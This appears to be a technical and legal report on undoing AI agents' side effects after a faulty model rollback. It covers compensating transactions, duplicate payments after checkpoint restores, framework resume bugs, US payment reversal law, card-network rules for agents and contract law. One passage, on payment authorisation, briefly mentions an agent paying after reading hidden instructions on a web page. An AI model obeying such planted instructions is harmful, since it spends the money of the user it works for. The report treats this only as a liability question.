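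In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method for this called a saga. An ordinary transaction locks the records it uses until all its changes are complete, which is impractical for a job that takes hours or involves several companies. A saga divides the job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs every step with another that compensates for it.

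Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write the steps as *T*₁ to *T*ₙ and the compensating steps as *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If step *j* fails, the software compensates for everything completed before it, starting with the latest:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, (*T*ⱼ fails), *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. They give no prices, so the amounts here are invented.

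| Step | Booking | Paid | Compensating step | Refund | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ | Flight to Berlin | $900 | *C*₁: cancel for a $150 fee | $750 | $150 |
| *T*₂ | Hotel in Berlin | $640 | *C*₂: cancel free of charge | $640 | $0 |
| *T*₃ | Train to Cologne | $80 | *C*₃: cancel for a $20 fee | $60 | $20 |
| *T*₄ | Hotel in Cologne | $300 | *C*₄: cancel free of charge | $300 | $0 |
| *T*₅ | Flight home | Fails, no seats left | | | |

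When *T*₅ fails, the agent has already spent $1,920. The software runs *C*₄, *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁ and recovers $1,750. The traveller is not left with half a trip, but has lost $170 in fees.

Undoing steps in reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent opens a customer account and then adds $50 of credit to it. If the software closes the account first, it may no longer be able to remove the credit.

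*T*₅ gets no compensating step because the rule assumes that a failed step did nothing. That assumption would be wrong if the airline made the booking but its reply got lost. Someone should check with the airline before *C*₄ runs, or the traveller may still have a flight home booked from a cancelled trip.

### Where a saga breaks

A compensating step can fail. The software can try again later if the hotel's website is down, but trying again won't help if free cancellation ended at noon. Someone then has to decide whether to pay, negotiate or keep the room. Finishing the job may then be cheaper than undoing it. For example, a flight home the next day might cost $60 more, which is less than the $170 in cancellation fees, and the traveller would still get the trip.

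Other people may also have acted on the half-finished job. Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so a colleague might see the Berlin flight in a shared calendar and pay $120 for a meeting room there. *C*₁ cancels the flight but not the room. Databases prevent this through isolation, which hides unfinished changes, and Chang and Geng acknowledge that SagaLLM relaxes it. SagaLLM tracks dependencies between operations within a workflow, but the colleague's booking is outside it.

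Finally, there may be no compensating step to run. The agent may have emailed the itinerary to a client, or used a tool whose developer never thought about cancellation.

### Planning the compensation or reading it from a log

In a fixed program, the developer knows the steps and can write the compensating ones in advance. An agent often chooses its steps as it goes. SagaLLM handles this by first having a language model draft a travel itinerary, which the user approves. The software then turns the itinerary into a sequence of bookings, each with a compensating action. It also saves confirmation numbers, cancellation terms and deadlines outside the model's context, so that it can still cancel a booking when the model can no longer supply those details.

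Chang and Geng's March 2025 evaluation provides little evidence about whether this works. They gave four models four scheduling problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, with and without a disruption, and described the errors in the resulting schedules. They reported no success rates, and the problems involved no actual bookings or cancellations.

In the wedding problem, an accident slows traffic around the airport at 1:00 p.m. DeepSeek R1's new schedule mistakenly had a guest leave for the airport just after 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40 in the original plan. A restarted agent that loses track of completed steps in the same way could repeat them. SagaLLM's permanent log of actions should prevent this, but the paper supports that claim only with argument.

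Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, let the agent choose its steps freely and work out the compensation afterwards. Their software sits between the agent and its tools and logs the inputs and result of every call. When a call fails, the software takes up to four steps:

1. It retries the call if the fault looks temporary.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
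3. If that fails too, it reads the log and runs the compensating actions in reverse order.
4. It adds a summary to the agent's context, so the agent knows which bookings no longer exist.

To cancel a flight, RAC needs the name of the cancelling tool and the booking reference. A developer can name the tool in the agent's settings, or the tool's author can name it in an extra MCP annotation, which Perera and colleagues propose to fill a gap in the standard ones. If neither does, a language model has to guess which tool to use, as it did in most of their tests.

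If RAC finds no compensating action, it treats the original step as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless commands such as printing text wouldn't stop the agent, and they acknowledge that it is a simplification. The rule is dangerous for clean-up because a sent message with no compensating action is treated as harmless too. In their published pseudocode, the rollback also stops and returns an error report as soon as a compensating action fails. If *C*₃ failed in the travel example, the Berlin hotel and the flight would stay booked until someone read the report.

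### What the tests of RAC show

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with ordinary LangGraph agents, running each task three times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. SagaLLM's published code didn't run, and its authors, Chang and Geng, didn't reply to an enquiry, so Perera and colleagues repaired the code. SagaLLM's results may therefore not reflect what its authors intended.

On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, RAC and SagaLLM had similar success rates, between 97 and 100 per cent. But a run also counted as a success if the agent handed the customer to a human and left nothing half done. In the telecom tasks, SagaLLM fully completed 2 per cent of runs and RAC 99 per cent.

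The more relevant tests involved failures that the task description hadn't mentioned. Perera and colleagues wrote three of these tasks themselves. The table shows how many runs out of three succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently, and leave nothing half done | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
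| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails, then cancel the first two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

RAC did best, but much of its lead disappeared when Perera and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4. With that model, the agent with recovery instructions matched RAC on all three tasks. Both succeeded in all three runs of the first two tasks, and no system succeeded in any run of the third, the flight task. Three runs per task are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that some of RAC's benefit came from making up for a weaker model.

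The number of cancellations also matters because a real airline could charge a fee for each one, although in a simulation they use only computing time. With Gemini, RAC recorded 15 compensating actions on the flight task, when one clean attempt needs only two. On the task with permanent machine failures, SagaLLM kept replanning in an extra run without limits on tokens or planning rounds, and carried out some 34,000 unnecessary compensations.

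### When the faulty task succeeded

Both systems start compensating when something fails. After a model rollback, the worst damage may come from tasks in which nothing failed. Suppose the traveller asked for June and the faulty version booked the whole trip for July. All five bookings went through and the agent reported success. No failure triggers *C*₅, so the bookings stay in place until a person notices the dates.

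RAC can respond to mistakes in meaning as well as to errors and timeouts, if a developer writes a prompt that checks results for them. A check that compared the dates with the request would have caught this mistake. But such a prompt only helps with the kinds of mistake the developer foresaw, and a faulty model may also be a poor checker.

Staff therefore have to start the compensation themselves, using the list of effects from the audit log. This differs from an automatic rollback in several ways:

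- **Scope.** RAC rolls back everything in its log. An agent may have handled forty tasks that week and got three wrong, so staff need to choose. Perera and colleagues leave partial rollback to future work.
- **Order.** The restored model may have built on the faulty bookings, for example by adding an airport transfer. Staff should cancel the transfer first, even though it belongs to a different session and model version.
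- **Cost.** If cancelling the flight home also costs $150, undoing the complete trip costs $320. Had someone noticed only after the hotels' cancellation deadlines, it could have cost up to $940 more.

The traveller may also prefer to keep the July trip. Staff have little choice but to act on a failed booking, but a completed one may still have some value, so they should ask before cancelling it.

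### The second $500

Once staff have dealt with the old effects, the restarted agent can create them again. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a bank transfer:

1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The software saves a checkpoint before the transfer.
2. The agent generates a reference number and sends the request, and the bank pays Bob.
3. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, and the agent crashes.
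4. The software restores the checkpoint, in which the transfer hasn't happened yet.
5. The agent generates a new reference number and sends the request again. The bank pays Bob another $500.

This is a more complicated form of the output commit problem. Services often protect against repeated requests with an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to each request. The service stores the key with the outcome. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored outcome without acting again. A program that never received an answer can then safely resend its request with the same key.

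The protection works only if the sender uses the same key each time. An ordinary program can save the key and resend it, but the agent made up the reference number for Bob's $500 on the spot. After the restore, it made up a different one, so the bank had no reason to connect the two requests. Turning down the model's randomness doesn't solve this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the output even at the setting that should always select the most likely next word.

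Some systems compute the key from the content of the request instead. This has a similar weakness, because a model might write "Invoice 2291" the first time and "Payment for invoice 2291" the second, which would produce different keys.

A safer design has conventional software, rather than the model, generate the idempotency key. The software can build the key from details that stay the same, such as the invoice number and instalment, and store it where a checkpoint restore can't remove it. The key then stays the same even if the model words the request differently after a restart. This doesn't help with services that don't accept keys, including most ordinary email.

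### How reliably the duplicate appears

Zheng and colleagues tested the transfer with the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. This is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates. But the test used one model and placed the checkpoint just before the payment, where a restore does the most harm, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

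They also collected user reports and documentation for 12 agent frameworks and products, and found problems with repeated or leftover tool effects in every one. CrewAI users reported duplicate emails, and users of n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, reported repeated charges. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The survey shows that repeated actions are a common complaint, but some of the reports involve causes other than restores, such as agents running in parallel.

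A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. If a manager approves one deletion and the agent carries it out, a checkpoint saved before the deletion may contain the approval but no record of its use. A service that checks only whether the approval is genuine may accept it again. The service needs its own record of used approvals that restoring the agent cannot change. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, a service with such a record rejected every reused approval.

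### Replay or a new branch

ACRFence, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, keeps a record of irreversible tool calls outside the agent. After a restore, it compares each new call with that record. A language model does the comparison, because it has to distinguish details that may vary, such as reference numbers and times, from those that express the purpose, such as the amount and recipient. There are three possible outcomes:

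- **Same purpose:** ACRFence returns the recorded result and doesn't make the call. The agent learns that the bank has paid Bob, and Bob gets no second payment.
- **Different purpose:** ACRFence blocks the call and shows the earlier one. The call can proceed only if someone explicitly starts a new branch, which marks the change as deliberate.
- **Used approval:** ACRFence warns the agent before it makes the call.

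Zheng and colleagues didn't implement ACRFence, so their experiments demonstrate only the problem it is meant to solve. They acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be misled by a deliberately deceptive request. It might also block a legitimate payment. If the user owes Bob two payments of $500, the second could look like a repetition of the first.

Replaying recorded results is right after a crash because the original action was presumably correct. After a rollback from a faulty model version, the recorded result may be the July booking that staff have just cancelled, and replaying it would lead the restored agent to treat the trip as booked. Operators therefore need to mark compensated actions in the record before they restart, so that neither the agent nor ACRFence treats them as complete.

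### What a checkpoint leaves out

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, published a broader test of restores in August. They ran 347 tasks on each of five frameworks, for 1,735 runs in all, restored each run to a randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes a different path the second time | A repeated random test misses a defect it found before | 67.7% |
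| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent remembers checking a file, but the file has reverted | 67.2% |
| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | A "tests passed" note survives next to the untested version of the code | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
| The agent forgets an outside effect | It requests a second cloud credential while the first stays active | 2.3% |

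Duplicate and forgotten effects fall in the last row, at 2.3 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute this low figure mainly to the choice of tasks, few of which touched outside services. A company whose agents spend the day paying invoices should expect a different distribution. The percentages describe faults after a forced restore, and those faults didn't necessarily lead to harm.

In a second experiment, on outside effects, Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources. They interrupted each one between the action and the record of its completion, testing both orders. When the agent acted before recording the action, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 workflows, because a restored agent with no record of the action can repeat it. When it recorded the action as complete before acting, recovery went wrong in 93, because the restored agent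 can skip an action that never happened. The interruption always came at the worst moment, so these figures measure how often recovery fails after such a crash, not how common such crashes are.

Changing the order therefore isn't enough. Agent libOS's separate records of intention and outcome are safer, because an intention doesn't claim that anything happened.

Wu and colleagues also found that saved sessions contained 1,357 references whose meaning depends on when they were written, including 222 uses of "now". If an agent noted on Tuesday that "the current price is correct", the note may be wrong when a checkpoint restores it on Friday. Software that writes the date and the actual price into the checkpoint avoids this.

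The clean-up also changes the outside world. A checkpoint saved before it contains the faulty version's record of which bookings exist and whom it has paid. If that record isn't updated, even a sound model resuming from the checkpoint could cancel a replacement booking because it doesn't match the old plan.

### How frameworks resume

In *Resume Means Resume*, also from August 2026, Khan tested whether five frameworks repeat finished work when they resume. As in the cancellation tests, Khan used simple programs without a language model and logged each effect separately.

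| Framework and situation | Did finished work run again? |
|---|---|
| LangGraph, after a pause for approval | No |
| LangGraph, after a crash | Yes, although the documentation says it won't |
| CrewAI, from a checkpoint after a failure | Yes, although the documentation says it won't |
| LlamaIndex Workflows, in its documented method for waiting on a person | Yes, as the documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph, after a crash in the middle of a step | No, because it couldn't resume at all |
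| AutoGen AgentChat, after loading the same saved state twice | No |

A developer who moves a payment program from one framework to another could therefore introduce duplicate payments without changing the program's logic. CrewAI's fault would be particularly hard to spot, because the framework had rebuilt its internal counter from the beginning and the counter showed the correct total after the restore. Only Khan's separate record showed that the step had taken effect twice. If the step had charged a customer's card, the second charge would have appeared in the payment provider's records but not in CrewAI.

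Khan found another fault that could undermine a clean-up. If staff return to the approval step for a payment in LangGraph 1.2.9 and change the answer from "yes" to "no", LangGraph stores the new answer but acts on the old one. The fault appeared in all 80 runs with two Claude models, and in an earlier live trial the tool ran a second time with the original value. LangGraph's rule makes it safe to send the same answer twice, but it prevents a person from changing their answer. Until they have tested a fix, staff should start a new run instead of rewinding to an old approval.

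A single approval can also trigger an action more than once if several processes answer the request at the same time. When 16 processes answered one LangGraph approval together, the approved action ran 16 times in each of ten trials, with both of the databases tested. Further answers can trigger the action again for about as long as the action takes to run. Two employees who answer the same request from different computers could therefore pay a supplier twice if the payment is slow.

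Khan's repair, REMIT, lets only the first process claim the approval in a shared database. With REMIT, the action ran once in each of ten trials on each of two databases. REMIT is off by default because inspecting a paused run can use up the claim unless the program marks the request as an inspection. Khan designed both the tests and the repair, as with SoundGate.

DBOS, an existing product, also did well. It is a durable-execution engine, which records the result of each step so that a long job can survive a crash. Khan killed a DBOS program after its first step, and the replacement process reused the recorded result without repeating the effect. DBOS also has a command for starting a new branch with a different decision, so it already offers a form of replay-or-branch. But it took about three to five times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval.

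This test involved no language model, so it doesn't address Zheng and colleagues' objection that such engines rely on a program making the same request again. A developer could avoid this problem by recording the model's exact request as its own step before sending it. After a crash, the engine would resend the recorded request instead of asking the model for a new one.

### What to give the restarted agent

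After a model rollback, it is usually safest to start a new session with a corrected account of the work, because restoring an old checkpoint also restores the faulty version's conversation and any approvals in it. Staff should cancel unused approvals from the faulty period and ask for new ones. What the new session should be told to do about each action in the account depends on what happened to that action.

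| What the records show | What the restarted agent should do | Idempotency key |
|---|---|---|
| Completed and correct | Use the recorded result and leave the service alone | None needed |
| Completed, then compensated for | Nothing, unless a person orders a new attempt | New |
| Outcome unknown | Wait until someone has checked with the service | Original, if a retry is needed |
| Never started | Carry on as usual | New |

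The second row is easy to get wrong because a key that prevents accidental repetition also prevents a deliberate second attempt. Suppose the software builds its keys from the trip number, and staff have cancelled the July flight. If the restored agent books the June flight with the same key, the airline's system may return the old July confirmation without booking anything, so the new booking needs a new key.

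The third row calls for the original key because the first request may still be in progress. However, a service can delete old keys after a while. If the fault took weeks to find, the service may treat even an exact repeat as new, and staff will have to rely on its transaction records instead.

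## Reversing payments, trades and contracts

An idempotency key can stop a restarted agent from sending Bob $500 twice, but it can't reverse a payment already made. Whether that money can be recovered depends on how the agent sent it and whether Bob has a right to keep it. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Devvret Rishi of Rubrik warned that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. Rubrik sells a tool for rewinding agents' changes to files and databases. Trades and contracts are hard to undo for the same reason, since the other party may already have relied on them.

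### Reversal rules for US payments

The table compares the main ways to pay in the United States. ACH, the Automated Clearing House, carries payroll, bills and other routine payments between banks in batches. A wire is a single transfer, often for a large sum. Instant payments travel over FedNow, which the Federal Reserve runs, or RTP, which belongs to a group of large banks. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep its value equal to that of a currency such as the dollar.

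| Payment | Who can ask, and on what grounds | By when | Must the recipient agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit card | The cardholder, for unauthorised use or a billing error, which includes goods not delivered as agreed | 60 days from the first statement that shows a billing error; the card networks' own windows are often 120 days | No, but the merchant can contest the claim |
| Consumer debit card | The account holder, for an unauthorised or incorrect transfer | 60 days from the statement, with less protection for late reports of a lost or stolen card | No, but the merchant can contest a claim under the network's rules |
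| ACH payment | The sender, through its bank, for a duplicate or a wrong recipient, amount or date | Five banking days after settlement | No, but the recipient's bank can return the reversal, for example if the account is empty |
| Wire | The sender, for any reason until its bank accepts the order; once the recipient's bank has accepted it, only if it was unauthorised, duplicated, too large or sent to someone with no right to it | No fixed deadline, but the grounds narrow as soon as a bank accepts the order | The bank that accepted the order must agree, and it may ask the recipient first |
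| Instant payment | The sender's bank can request the money back, but has no right to it | No deadline, because there is no right to reversal | Yes |
| Stablecoin | Nobody has a general right to reversal | None | Yes, unless the issuer steps in |

Federal Regulation Z sets the rules for credit cards, and Regulation E sets them for debit cards and other electronic transfers. Visa, Mastercard and other networks add chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank takes the payment back from the merchant's bank. Nacha, an association of financial institutions, writes the ACH rules. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs wire transfers.

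Suppose a bookshop's agent pays a $4,000 printing bill twice. If it paid by ACH, the shop's bank can reverse the second payment as long as staff notice within five banking days. If it paid by wire, a duplicate is a valid ground for cancellation, but the printer's bank still has to agree. If it used FedNow, the shop's bank can only ask for the money back. A fraudster won't return it, but an honest printer who wants to keep a customer probably will.

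Suppose the shop's agent pays $4,000 for books that nobody wanted. The ACH and wire rules offer no ground for reversal, because the right seller received the right amount on the right day. Those rules cover faults in the payment, not in the decision to buy. The shop has to rely on the seller's returns policy or on contract law.

An agent can also let another company take money from an account, for example by starting a subscription. A consumer's bank can generally return an unauthorised ACH debit within 60 days of settlement, but for most business debits the limit is two banking days. A company with a faulty purchasing agent should therefore check its account every day. Consumers who send money abroad through a remittance service have the right to cancel within 30 minutes if the recipient hasn't yet received the money.

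Stablecoin payments offer the least protection. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons of the rules for agents' purchases, describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website without human involvement. The payment settles instantly, and nobody can demand a chargeback. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze or unwind transfers, but most require a court order or a request from the authorities.

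Even where the law favours the sender, recovery can take years. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, and sent them nearly $900 million. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million. A trial judge ruled for those lenders in 2021, partly because Revlon owed them the money, although it wasn't yet due. An appeal court reversed the ruling in September 2022, reasoning in part that the lenders should have suspected a mistake.

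### Whether an agent's payment is "unauthorised"

A consumer whose agent overspends might expect the bank to refund the payment as unauthorised. Under Regulation E, a US federal rule, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

There is an exception if the consumer gave someone the card, code or other means of access. That person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. Under the regulator's official interpretation, the consumer is fully liable even when a relative or co-worker spends more than the consumer allowed.

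Lawyers disagree about how far this applies to AI. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats the question of whether the user or the bank is responsible as mostly settled. In the firm's view, anyone who gives an AI agent their login or card details is responsible for the result, as they would be if they had given the details to a person, unless they had already told the bank that the agent's access was over or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for retail banks, considers it uncertain how the rules apply to agents. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight disputes, found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the responsible federal regulator as of November 2026.

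Much of the uncertainty concerns the word "person", which Regulation E defines as a natural person or an organisation. An AI agent is neither. On one reading, the consumer gave the card to the company that runs the agent, so the exception applies. On another, the agent is a tool that the consumer used to make the payment. The consumer bears the loss on both readings, so Goodwin's conclusion is more likely under the present wording.

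FBT Gibbons describes an agent that is told to buy a replacement filter and buys the wrong one at twice the price. The consumer gave the agent access and set it a general task, so the payment may well count as authorised even though the consumer didn't want that filter. The firm regards this as a gap in a law written before people could delegate shopping to software.

Credit cards give the consumer slightly more protection, even though the test for authority is broader. It includes apparent authority, meaning authority that the agent seems to others to have, and an agent with a working card probably has it. Goodwin notes that a consumer can also dispute goods that they didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed, and that the merchant usually bears this loss. If the merchant sent exactly the filter that the agent ordered, the consumer would do better to refuse the delivery and argue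 that they didn't accept it.

Companies have much less protection, since Regulation E covers only consumer accounts. Under Article 4A, a company and its bank can agree on a reasonable security procedure, such as a login and a code. According to Goodwin, if the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the company is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it. An agent that has the login and receives the code will pass the procedure even if it chooses a bad recipient.

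The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance, *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, treats certain transfers as unauthorised when someone made them with stolen login details or details obtained by fraud. This would probably cover a transfer by an attacker who tricked an agent into revealing a password. It is less clear whether a payment counts as unauthorised if the agent makes it itself after reading hidden instructions on a web page, because the consumer gave the agent access.

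How soon the consumer reports a theft affects how much they can lose. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits for a lost or stolen card or code:

- **Within two business days of learning of the loss:** at most $50.
- **Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement:** at most $500.
- **After that:** no limit on transfers made after the 60 days and before the report, if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented them.

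In one of Benton's examples, a thief steals a card on 1 January and takes $700 within a week. The bank sends a statement on 30 January, the thief takes another $400 on 10 April, and the consumer calls the bank the next day. The consumer can lose $500 of the first sum and all of the second, a total of $900 out of $1,100. If the thief never had a card or code, the consumer isn't liable for transfers up to the sixtieth day.

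Because of these limits, the clean-up includes calling the bank. Withdrawing a faulty model doesn't notify the bank, and until someone tells it that the agent is no longer allowed to make payments, the agent's later transfers may still count as authorised.

### What the agent payment schemes record

Card networks and technology companies have started to keep evidence of what the user asked for. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for payments by agents to 18 April 2026. The table, drawn from FBT Gibbons, Chargeflow and American Express's terms, shows what Visa's rules and some related schemes record or limit.

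| Scheme | What it records or limits |
|---|---|
| Visa's rules for agent platforms | The cardholder's consent and identity, instructions with an expiry date, and an order confirmation available for at least 120 days |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Signatures that identify an approved agent, link it to a consumer and tie the request to the payment details |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (Stripe and OpenAI) | A payment token that works only for one merchant and one basket total |
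| Agent Payments Protocol (started by Google) | Signed mandates for what the user wanted and what the basket contained |
| Verifiable Intent (Mastercard and Google) | A tamper-resistant record that links the user's identity and intention to the agent's action |
| American Express's developer kit | The purchase intention that the cardholder confirmed, with details of the basket planned |

These records are most useful when an agent plainly broke an instruction. If the signed mandate allowed $150 and the agent spent $190, the records show the breach without anyone having to rely on the user's memory. Some of the schemes can also block the payment, since a token limited to one basket can't be used for another.

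They help less when the agent misunderstood the instruction. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* describes a user who lets an agent make travel purchases under $500 and gets the wrong flight. The account was valid, the price was within the limit and the airline did its job. To resolve the dispute, someone would need to know what the user asked for, how the agent understood it and why it chose that flight. Visa's 120-day confirmation records only what the agent ordered.

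Visa has acknowledged this problem. It connected its network to ChatGPT in June 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026) quoted its product chief, Jack Forestell, as saying that in a dispute Visa would ask, as usual, whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Forestell conceded that something could go wrong between the two, and said Visa was changing its tokens and data collection to prevent it.

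Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 are less favorable to the user. According to Chargeflow, they make the cardholder responsible for any action by the agent's provider and add no new dispute procedure. A merchant can cite the rule on responsibility against a cardholder who claims that the agent acted alone, although the existing grounds for dispute remain. Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents when FBT Gibbons examined them. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by the card payment processor Worldpay, finds that it is largely unresolved who pays when a dispute goes beyond simple fraud.

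Fortune (2026) reported in April that American Express had promised to cover agents' mistakes itself. Under its terms, set out in *The next generation of commerce*, the company would refund US cardholders when a registered agent departs from a purchase intention they confirmed. Cardholders must first try to return the goods where possible, and a claim may fail if the request used subjective terms such as "best" or "really nice".

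Under these terms, someone who asks for headphones under $150 and receives a $190 pair would have a good claim, but someone who asks for the best headphones under $150 and dislikes the choice probably wouldn't. The company described the protection as a future service and can change the terms at any time, so operators shouldn't count on it yet.

The user may also have a claim against the platform that supplied the agent. Goodwin points out that following Visa's rules doesn't protect a platform from a customer who alleges that it broke its contract or exceeded its authority. Such a claim doesn't reverse the merchant's sale, and its value depends on the platform's terms of service, which often limit what the platform has to pay.

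European consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without proving a mistake or giving any other reason. This right doesn't cover hotel bookings for fixed dates or made-to-order goods. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would keep consumers' rights intact when an agent buys for them. According to Chargeflow, it would also let consumers choose whether the agent must ask before every purchase, some purchases or none. The proposal isn't law, and it leaves the validity of contracts to each country.

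### Clearly erroneous trades

Stock exchanges reverse trades only on narrow grounds because a buyer may resell shares within seconds. In the United States, an exchange can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price, size or other terms contain an obvious mistake. A firm must normally request a review within 30 minutes of the trade.

In practice, the exchange decides whether to cancel a trade mostly by comparing its price with a reference price, usually that of the last sale before it. During normal trading hours, the difference generally has to be at least 10 per cent for shares priced up to $25, 5 per cent for shares above $25 and up to $50, and 3 per cent for more expensive shares. An agent that buys 4,000 shares instead of 40 at the market price will therefore probably have to keep or resell them.

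The exchanges narrowed the rules further in 2022. They now rely mainly on price bands, which apply during normal hours and block trades too far from recent prices. An exchange won't usually review a trade within the bands, so a firm is unlikely to get it cancelled.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, found out how little these rules protect someone whose software fails. The failure predates AI agents, but staff made it worse with a rollback. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its findings are in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*:

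1. In 2005 Knight moved a piece of code in the program that sent its orders to the market. The move disabled a check that should have stopped an old, unused function once it had filled a customer's order. Nobody removed the function.
2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on its servers but missed one of the eight. The new code reused a switch that had once started the old function.
3. On the morning of 1 August, orders arrived with the switch on. Seven servers handled them correctly, while the eighth started the old function and kept sending orders that it had already filled.
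4. Staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that had it. The old function then started on those servers too.

The faulty program sent millions of orders while processing 212 small ones from customers. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Feldman's summary of the case, notes that no second technician had checked the installation and nobody had retested the old function after the 2005 change. Emails mentioning the error reached staff before the market opened, but Knight hadn't set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them.

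The rollback failed because the earlier version was safe only while nobody used the switch. Before restoring an old version, staff should find out which inputs have changed since it last ran. Knight's staff could also have stopped all the servers from sending orders and investigated afterwards.

The fault lasted about 45 minutes and affected 154 stocks. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved at least 30 per cent, the threshold for cancelling trades in an event involving so many stocks, so most of the trades stood. Knight had traded 397 million shares and, according to an SEC statement reported by Courthouse News, lost more than $460 million. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

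### When an automated system binds its user

Outside payment networks and exchanges, reversal depends on whether the agent made a binding contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), in force in every US state except New York, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person's review. Section 14 allows two such programs to make a contract even if no person was aware of their actions. A company therefore can't get out of a purchase just because no employee approved it.

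Section 10 gives individuals a way out of some mistakes. Suppose a reader wants one copy of a novel, types 11 by accident and orders from a shop whose program offers no chance to check or correct the number. The reader can avoid the order if three conditions hold:

- The reader tells the shop promptly after learning of the mistake.
- The reader follows the shop's reasonable instructions for returning the books.
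- The reader hasn't used the books or gained anything from them.

This right covers an individual's own mistake in dealing with someone else's program. It doesn't clearly help if the reader asked for one copy and their own agent ordered 11, because the reader made no mistake. Section 10 also covers parties who agreed on a procedure for catching errors. If the shop agreed to confirm any order above ten copies but didn't, a reader who had followed the procedure could avoid the order.

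The ordinary law of mistake governs the rest. In most US states, when only one party was mistaken, that party can escape the contract only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and seriously affected the bargain. The party must also show that they didn't bear the risk of it, and that the other side had reason to know of it, caused it, or would benefit so unfairly that a court shouldn't enforce the deal. A shop has little reason to doubt an order for 11 novels, which might come from a book club, but it should question an order for 4,000 from a private address.

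The UN Information Service (2024) announced in July 2024 that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) had adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. The law was written with AI in mind, and countries can choose whether to enact it. It covers automated systems whether or not they always respond in the same way to the same input (UNCITRAL, 2024), so it includes language models.

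Two of its articles bear on a faulty agent. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. The user can't avoid this just because the result was unexpected. Under Article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

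Under these articles, the order for 4,000 novels would count as the reader's, but the shop might be unable to enforce it. It is harder to say what "knew" means if the shop's own program accepted the order and no person saw it.

### Quoine v B2C2

Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, faced that question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 used its own software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the outside prices that the exchange depended on, and most offers to buy and sell disappeared.

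The platform's software then wrongly flagged some customers who had borrowed to trade as running out of collateral. It closed their positions by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at the best price available. B2C2's software had too little price data to calculate an offer, so it used a preset price of about 10 bitcoin for each ether. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, instead of about 12 bitcoin at the earlier rate. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) puts the price at roughly 250 times the earlier rate.

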